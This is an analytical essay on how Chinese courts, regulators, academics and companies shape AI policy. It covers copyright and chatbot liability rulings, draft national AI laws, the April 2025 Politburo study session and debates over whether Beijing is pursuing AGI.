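Courts influence AI through individual cases, not through general rules on AI companions or orders for every platform to add labels. They have to decide the case in front of them even when the law has no provisions on AI. Costigan describes one such case in detail in *Copyrighting, Right*, an essay she first published in the magazine *Kernel*.

A man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of an idealised young woman. He refined them through a series of prompts and posted them on the social platform Rednote. A woman surnamed Liu reposted them elsewhere without crediting him or including his watermark. Li sued her for 5,000 yuan. Liu replied that she had found the pictures through an ordinary web search and had made no money from them.

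The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li in November 2023. China's Copyright Law has no rule on whether an AI-generated image can have copyright, so the court applied the law's general definition of a "work". It found that the pictures were art, original, expressive and the product of intellectual effort. The court treated the software as a tool, like a camera, and Li as the author. It ordered Liu to apologise publicly and pay Li 500 yuan, a tenth of what Li had asked for.

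The judge, Ge Zhu, explained the reasoning at a University of Hong Kong event two months later. She said that recognising users as authors would encourage them to create more with AI, which would increase developers' profits and help the industry grow. She also worried that people would hide their use of AI if only work made without it were protected. Her first argument is industrial policy. The court had to choose between plausible readings of an old law, and it considered which would be better for Chinese AI.

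The ruling had limited force as policy because it did not bind other courts, and some have refused copyright for AI-generated images. A court, unlike a ministry, also can't choose which problem to address until someone brings a suit. Costigan points out that Li is a copyright lawyer who specialises in AI, so this case may not have reached the court entirely by chance.

In Costigan's second case, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company's image service liable in February 2024 for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, at a user's request. The plaintiff company held exclusive rights to the character in China. The court and the regulator were working in the same direction here, since the CAC's generative AI measures already required providers to respect intellectual property and the lawsuit gave a rights holder a way to get a remedy.

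From these cases Costigan concludes that American lawyers work with less clear rules than their Chinese counterparts, and that China has not given up on copyright "for the little guy". The two winners she cites are a specialist lawyer and a company, neither of them a typical "little guy". The Chinese position is also less settled than her comparison suggests, since the courts disagree and rely on general copyright law much as American courts do. In its introduction to an August 2024 interview with Costigan, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations said that courts in both countries were having to decide who owns art made with AI.

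### Local courts and the top court

The subtitle of Costigan's September 2025 essay on Hangzhou, "Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation", describes the city's courts as trying to keep generative AI in line while encouraging local development. MLex reported that guidance from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court the month before had warned against using "technological neutrality" as a reason to ignore risks to the public.

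A later Hangzhou case shows how a court can protect developers without exempting them from liability. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The chatbot gave the wrong address for a campus, and its replies included an assurance that the address was right and a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, but in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Under the test it applied, a mistake alone does not make a provider liable; the provider must also have been at fault.

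Five months later, a court in Nanjing held a provider liable for false AI-generated information that damaged someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) noted that this court also stopped short of strict liability, which would have made the provider pay whether or not it was at fault. The two courts took a similar approach but reached different results.

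Courts agree less about what counts as fault. Judges in Shanghai and Hangzhou differed on when a platform is a neutral service and when it actively takes part in creating or distributing content, according to MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025). This ordinary disagreement between courts isn't evidence that they are competing for control of AI policy.

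The Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules on AI disputes, containing 24 articles, on 7 September 2026. The court said in its announcement that China has no dedicated AI law, so judges should make full use of existing laws. The rules cover liability for deepfakes, false AI output and self-driving cars, among other things. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after receiving notice of infringing content. Users can also be liable if they deliberately prompt a system to produce content that harms others.

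Some of these rules complement the agencies' work. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, for instance, already barred excessive price discrimination, and the court has now explained when a business may be liable to customers for it. The announcement also cites the 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for rules on who owns AI-generated material and who is responsible for AI services. It says central government and Party bodies, industry representatives and scholars supported the drafting. The top court is presenting itself as carrying out the leadership's plan, which leaves little room for an open contest with the ministries. It deliberately made no rule on questions where it found no consensus, and said it would wait for more experience.

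## How much influence do academics and companies have on Chinese AI policy?

Academics and companies have had real influence on what Chinese AI rules contain, but much less on what the government regulates or when. The best evidence comes from the history of China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes. Costigan has commented on two of the channels open to academics, draft laws and lectures to the Politburo. In DigiChina's forums, when she writes about companies, she mostly describes how officials influence them.

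### Where the first AI rules came from

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backward from the finished rules to find where their terms and requirements came from. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the economy and society; the views of Xi and the Party; debate among academics, journalists and companies; and finally the agencies that write the text. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. Xi and other top leaders set the general direction but did little to shape the specific rules.

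The Party did supply the topic, which was recommendation algorithms. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the magazine Caijing that the company's news app, Toutiao, simply matched readers with what interested them and didn't need an editor-in-chief. People's Daily rebutted him that month, and in September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. Toutiao had been China's most popular news app, but its popularity didn't protect it once officials saw it as a threat to their control of the news.

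The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a worry about news feeds, but outsiders then widened them to protect workers. In 2020 a magazine article, which drew on work by Chinese sociologists of labour, described how delivery companies' algorithms put couriers in danger by setting their routes and delivery times. The article caused a public outcry. Within a year the draft rules included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and the final text covers their pay and rest.

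Technology companies had their clearest success in steering regulators away from the word "deepfakes" and towards the blander "deep synthesis". Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television drama. The term "deep synthesis" entered Chinese discussions of AI only in 2020, and the CAC used it in the title of the 2022 rules. Those rules also cover generated text, audio and virtual scenes, which makes them much broader than a regulation of deepfakes alone.

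Sheehan's method finds influence well but is bad at measuring how common it is, because he starts from provisions in the final text and so misses proposals that officials ignored.

### Companies in committees and consultations

Companies also take part before a draft exists. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which several ministries had set up two years earlier, to form a committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's think tank, led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Leading platforms joined the workshops.

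According to Sheehan, the committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their right to choose. It also wrote technical requirements for news recommendation systems, which became an official certification by 2020. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes. The CAC learned how the technology worked before it wrote detailed rules, while companies got early information about the direction of the rules and a certificate they could show to government buyers. The alliance set up a similar committee on AI safety and security in 2023, under the same director.

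Companies' influence depends on how accommodating the CAC is at the time. Sheehan writes that the CAC left a lot to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019, then became much less accommodating until 2022. Companies had more influence in 2023, when they and scholars were among those who pushed the CAC to soften its rules on generative AI.

Experts who comment on policy are sometimes also partly involved in making it. Hong Yanqing, who proposed the three-part test for emotional interaction with chatbots, sits on the committee preparing the standard, so it would be misleading to count his proposal as outside pressure.

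In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu go further than Sheehan. They reject the idea of a "monolithic, state-driven model" and argue that the state, companies and society "co-produce" the norms of Chinese AI governance. They study content regulation and the systems that limit children's time online, which date back to 2005. In both cases, they argue, regulators adapted old tools to new technology, and social and commercial concerns shaped the result along with the Party's interest in staying in power.

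This usefully corrects accounts that explain every Chinese rule as a means of control. But Chen and Xu chose these cases partly because public and private actors visibly interact in them, so they were likely to find cooperation. They accept that politically sensitive areas need separate study. The term "co-produce" also doesn't specify who prevails when companies and regulators disagree. ByteDance writes its own community rules, but the CAC can remove its apps from app stores.

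The 15th Five-Year Plan offers companies more influence over research, though this doesn't give them a say in the rules they must follow. Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in DigiChina's March 2026 forum that the plan calls for companies to participate more in national decisions on technological innovation. Leading firms would get more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners in state-funded projects. Murphy found the plan short on specifics.

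In the same forum, Charles Sun described companies adapting to the state before it required them to. The AI developer Zhipu optimised its models for Chinese chips before the plan was final, because large public-sector contracts had in practice come to depend on doing so. This is closer to Costigan's account, in which officials signal to companies what they want.

### Scholars' draft laws

Academics have the most freedom when they draft a whole law. In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released a "Model Law" on AI. Its main tool was a "negative list": companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and would only have to file a record for everything else. The draft also proposed a National AI Office. Developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, would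 need an independent body made up mainly of outsiders to oversee their work.

Costigan welcomed the draft in DigiChina's forum that month. She compared it favourably with two Western open letters. Elon Musk had signed one, which called for a pause in AI development, and Sam Altman had signed the other, which was about reducing AI's risks. She thought such letters distracted from harms that AI was already causing, while the CASS team had written actual rules. She also quoted Wang Jun, one of the drafters, who argued that clear obligations would be good for business because consumers' distrust was holding the industry back.

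Costigan described the negative list as covering firms and services that are "off-limits", which is too strong. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, explained in the same forum that items on the list would need a permit. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, noted that the draft had no list of banned applications. The effect of a permit system depends on what needs a permit and who gets one, and the drafters had not set criteria for the list. Costigan was more careful about transparency, which she thought the law would increase "if not to the people, then at least to the party-state".

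Mingli Shi, another contributor, doubted that a National AI Office would end the overlap between agencies. China's privacy law had already given the CAC authority to coordinate, yet several regulators still shared the work. A new office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

Two more drafts appeared in the spring of 2024. The first, translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) reports that experts from six universities and an academy wrote it at the government's prompting. Several institutions published the other draft, version 2.0 of the Model Law, in April. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for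 AI Law* (2024) explains that this version separated licensing from simple registration to avoid overburdening companies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the rival draft as more flexible.

Scholars can also bring companies' complaints into the debate. In October 2026 Zhejiang University published its own draft AI law. Scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026) that the draft responds to companies' objections to duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. It also aims to protect users' rights.

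### Still no national AI law

None of these drafts has become law. Costigan hoped to compare the CASS proposals with an official text, but more than three years later that still isn't possible. The State Council planned to send an AI law to the legislature in 2024, but no official draft appeared. In its May 2026 annual plan, the State Council again called for faster work on a comprehensive law. The legislature's plan was more cautious, assigning research and drafting to the relevant bodies without setting a date for any review.

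On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, promised to speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with narrower laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin reported that China still had no national AI law at that point. The legislature's Standing Committee, which ended its session three days later, ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) listed no AI statute among the new laws.

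Some academics prefer to wait, so the delay doesn't prove that academics lack influence. Zhi Zhenfeng, also of CASS, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should keep making laws for separate fields first, and pass a unified law once lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work in practice. 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, reports an early consensus among scholars against writing one comprehensive law in a single step.

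Long delays can also leave draft laws outdated, as happened with China's privacy law. CASS scholars drafted a text in 2005 at a government office's request, but technology changed so much before the law passed that little of their draft survived, according to Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief. AI is changing faster, and the 2023 and 2024 drafts may already be becoming outdated.

### The April 2025 Politburo session

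Academics who lecture to the Politburo get an afternoon with China's most powerful officials. The Politburo holds these study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on one policy issue. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the first session on AI since 2018. Zheng also made policy suggestions, according to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The summary doesn't include these suggestions, so outsiders can't compare them with what Xi said afterwards.

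Xi called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, wider use of AI in industry, and an AI-led "paradigm shift in scientific research". He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technology monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

In DigiChina's forum on the session, Costigan focused on the phrase "paradigm shift". Foreign AI researchers had long used it for leaps in capability, and she thought it was catching on within the Party. She argued that Beijing's meaning included that of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who used it for the new techniques behind "reasoning" models, but also covered scientific discovery, economic development and new laws. From this, she inferred that policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI.

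The phrase "paradigm shift" is too weak to support the inference. Xi was talking about how scientists do research, and a leader can want AI to transform chemistry without having any view on AGI. Costigan's own examples from the state press, which range from factories to administrative law, suggest that officials apply this fashionable expression to almost anything. "Deep synthesis" is much better evidence of influence because, unlike "paradigm shift", it can be traced. It was a rare term with a known starting date, and companies had promoted it before it appeared in the title of a regulation.

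Costigan had better support for rejecting the assumption that the Party would block AGI for fear of losing control. Xi's speech neither prohibited nor endorsed AGI.

Helen Toner was struck by how little the message had changed even though the technology had. She also noted that the speaker, Zheng, is an older kind of machine learning researcher, known for computer vision and pattern recognition, which suggests that the leadership had no special interest in the latest language models. The Party picks its lecturers, so an invitation may be better evidence of what leaders want to hear than of an academic's ability to persuade them.

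In independent researcher Kristy Loke's reading, China's goal is wide adoption of AI, which it believes can win its competition with the United States without a race to AGI. Part of Loke's evidence is that after ChatGPT's release, the government worked on market reforms and on access to computing power and data across the country, and didn't put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI developers. These actions are stronger evidence than vocabulary because they involve money and administrative effort.

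Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought people worried about AI safety were gaining influence, although they remained a minority in Chinese policy circles. He called the phrase "unprecedented risks" Xi's most direct acknowledgment of the issue so far. He also traced Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and foreign scientists. That link has the same weakness as Costigan's argument, because the phrase is broad and CSET translates it as "international public good".

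The specific safety measures in the speech are stronger evidence for Singer, but they weren't entirely new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised two months before the session. They thought it unusual for such a high-level summary to spend a whole paragraph on safety, but were unsure it would speed anything up because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. When TC260 listed loss of human control among AI's risks that September, it may have been following Xi's speech or its existing plan.

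Singer thought the speech also lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association has an obvious diplomatic purpose. DigiChina's February 2025 newsletter noted that the international network of safety institutes had initially left China out, and that China was positioning CnAISDA to take part. There is less evidence of its influence at home. Singer inferred that influence from Xi's words and didn't name a rule the association had changed, and Costigan's forum entry doesn't mention it.

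### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

If companies set China's AI goals, AGI would probably be more prominent among them. Costigan notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to create it. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). The five-year plan only encourages researchers to explore ways of achieving AGI.

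In March 2026 Costigan published the essay "AGI Later, AI Prudence Now", subtitled "Beijing is not on board with the race to AGI, however defined." This is compatible with the description "tacitly supportive", though it sounds like a retreat from it, because a government can approve of research into AGI and still refuse to treat it as a race. Costigan took roughly that position in DigiChina's forum the same month.

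In 2025, Costigan was answering people who thought the Party would suppress AGI, and she expected Beijing to promote it. By 2026, her emphasis had shifted to patience. The later view has better support because it rests on the government's one-year and five-year plans.

Other specialists think AGI matters more to Beijing than this. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China pursues both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and that the AI+ plan of August 2025 made AGI-linked targets part of national policy. The label "AGI-linked" involves some interpretation, because Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan, released seven months after AI+, the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

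Spending is better evidence of the government's aims than the wording of its policies. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic points to an MIIT funding round that grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and whose projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, a tiny number by American standards. The believer replies that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives. The ministry's modest projects support Costigan's later view of the central government, but they are much weaker evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek might build with their own money.
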